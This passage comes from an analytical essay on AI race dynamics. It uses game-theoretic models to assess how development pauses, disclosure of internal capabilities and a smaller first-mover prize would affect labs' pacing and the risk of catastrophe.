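Gan's calibration gives a rough estimate of how much a wait could reduce risk. It models a single pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues but computing power stops growing. A two-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 69 per cent, and a three-month pause to about 66 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumption that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent. Amodei's wait might apply several times, which would add to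 the benefit, but later waits would leave more dangerous models in use while safety research caught up.

These calculations hold the laboratories' behaviour fixed, but a wait might change it. Suppose the rule lowers the top speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model from 1 to v for both firms. The two cutoffs become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. If a new generation takes six months to build and a three-month wait follows each one, v is two thirds. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to about 0.17 and 0.33. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the wait turns a race in which pacing was impossible into one in which racing is no longer an equilibrium.

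This is probably too optimistic, because laboratories could use the wait to install chips and prepare their next training run, then move faster when it ended. In Gan's model, where computing power doubles every six months, halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to 22. If preparation during the wait kept v at 0.9, the cutoffs in the example would be 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would remain an equilibrium.

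A required wait that begins when a laboratory has a much stronger model also differs from a speed limit, because a laboratory may hurry to reach that point so that its wait ends sooner. If rivals abroad are exempt, the rule restricts only some developers and has the problems described above.

### Disclosure of internal capabilities

The argument against disclosure in one-shot models is that a team takes more risk when it sees a close rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, however, publishing the capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. In both cases, the risk is zero if the teams don't know even their own capabilities. Jensen and colleagues report that in later work by Emery-Xu and co-authors,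 public knowledge of capabilities generally reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

In one-shot models, a team cannot respond later to what it learns. In a long race, rivals can respond, and a firm that expects them to will be more reluctant to exceed a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a firm's new model stays hidden for a time L before the firm deploys it. Only deployed models earn profits or create risk. A firm that secretly starts to race builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and if the rival then races at the same speed, the firm keeps that lead.

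Proposition 4 compares the value of this deviation with the value of pacing. Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails at every lag, and above the upper cutoff it is possible at every lag. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard can never reach the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible only up to a critical lag.

To put this in years, suppose that a racing firm's profit grows by 70 per cent a year if its rival stands still and by 5 per cent a year if its rival races too. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year, safety advances at half of racing speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. The formula in Proposition 4 then gives these critical lags:

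| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 3% | 2.4 months |
| 5% | 11 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years |
| 35% or more | Any lag |

If laboratories keep models to themselves for about six months, disclosure would make pacing possible at a hazard of 3 per cent, while at 5 per cent pacing would be possible without it. These thresholds would change with the assumed profits, but disclosure always matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Disclosure never guarantees pacing, because racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

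Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each laboratory could shorten the lag. Amodei's proposal includes such evaluators, but they would shorten the lag only if rivals learned of the findings. The White House accord requires audits but, as Gan points out, does not require companies to publish the results.

Publishing research findings is a different policy from revealing how capable a model is. If all laboratories shared every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. Gan shows that their combined research would then fall to the level of the common rule. Delayed publication or some secret research would restore some of the contest, and publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

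### A smaller prize for being first

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, halving enmity doubles each team's safety level, up to a maximum of 1. In Gan's calibration, cutting the prize's share of industry value from 50 to 25 per cent reduces the research share from 50 to about 8 per cent and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. Making a head start matter half as much would have almost the same effect.

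But a smaller prize also changes how laboratories respond to each other. With three laboratories, a prize share of 25 per cent makes the prize worth only as much as what each laboratory keeps if it loses. This ratio of 1 is below the threshold of 3, so research shares become substitutes, and a small slowdown by one laboratory makes the others speed up. Reducing the prize could therefore undermine a government policy that relies on one laboratory to set an example by slowing down.

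In the race to two wins, halving the prize halves every player's effort and leaves the slopes of their best replies unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, only the profit that a lead brings, so a policy's effect depends on how it reduces that profit. A proportional tax on profits scales every payoff equally and leaves the equilibria unchanged. Transferring profit from the leader to the follower lowers both α and β. If α falls from 2 to 1.6 and β from 1 to 0.6, with g at 1/2, the upper cutoff for risk, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium, falls from 1 to 0.8. The lower cutoff, above which pacing becomes possible, stays at 0.5.

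Protecting only the follower can make pacing impossible. If public money offsets half of what a firm loses when its rival advances, β falls from 1 to 0.5 and α stays at 2. The lower cutoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so firms can no longer pace at a constant hazard of 0.6. The cutoff rises because firms that do each other less harm profit more from advancing together, and so give up more when they slow down together.

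### Do these rules protect incumbents?

Critics of government intervention, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The race models do little to answer this objection, since having fewer competitors is an advantage in most of them. Fragmentation raises the risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four.

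Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, without counting what consumers gain from better or cheaper AI or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions, so the model cannot be used to determine how much slowing down would be best for society. A company's motive also cannot be inferred from its support for regulation. According to UChicago Harris, firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, but a firm that wanted protection from new competitors might support the same rules.

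The details of a rule affect who benefits. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models gives smaller companies time to catch up, while requiring expensive audits of everyone favours large companies, which can most easily afford them. Gan notes that meetings between laboratories to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and favours keeping rules on research pace separate from agreements on prices or output.

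The table compares each policy's one-shot prediction with its effect in long races. "Kept" means that the policy still works in the predicted direction.

| Policy | One-shot prediction | In a long race | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that lets safety advance faster | Lower risk, partly offset by changes in speed | Makes pacing easier to sustain | Kept |
| Safety research that only makes advanced models less dangerous | Lower risk, partly offset by more speed | Can make pacing impossible | Conditional on how close the hazard is to a cutoff |
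| Slowing only the leader | Rivals usually slow too, but a narrower lead can reduce safety | Rivals may speed up, especially if the leader can never respond | Conditional on the size of the lead and the leader's freedom to respond |
| A fixed wait | Everyone slows if the rule covers everyone | Favours pacing if it lowers every developer's average speed | Kept for a general speed limit; unknown for a wait that a new model triggers |
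| Disclosure of internal capabilities | Can raise or lower risk | Makes pacing possible at some intermediate levels of risk | Conditional on the risk and the lag |
| A smaller prize for being first | Less speed and lower risk | Discourages racing if profit moves from leader to follower, but can hinder pacing if only the follower's losses shrink | Conditional on how the prize is reduced |
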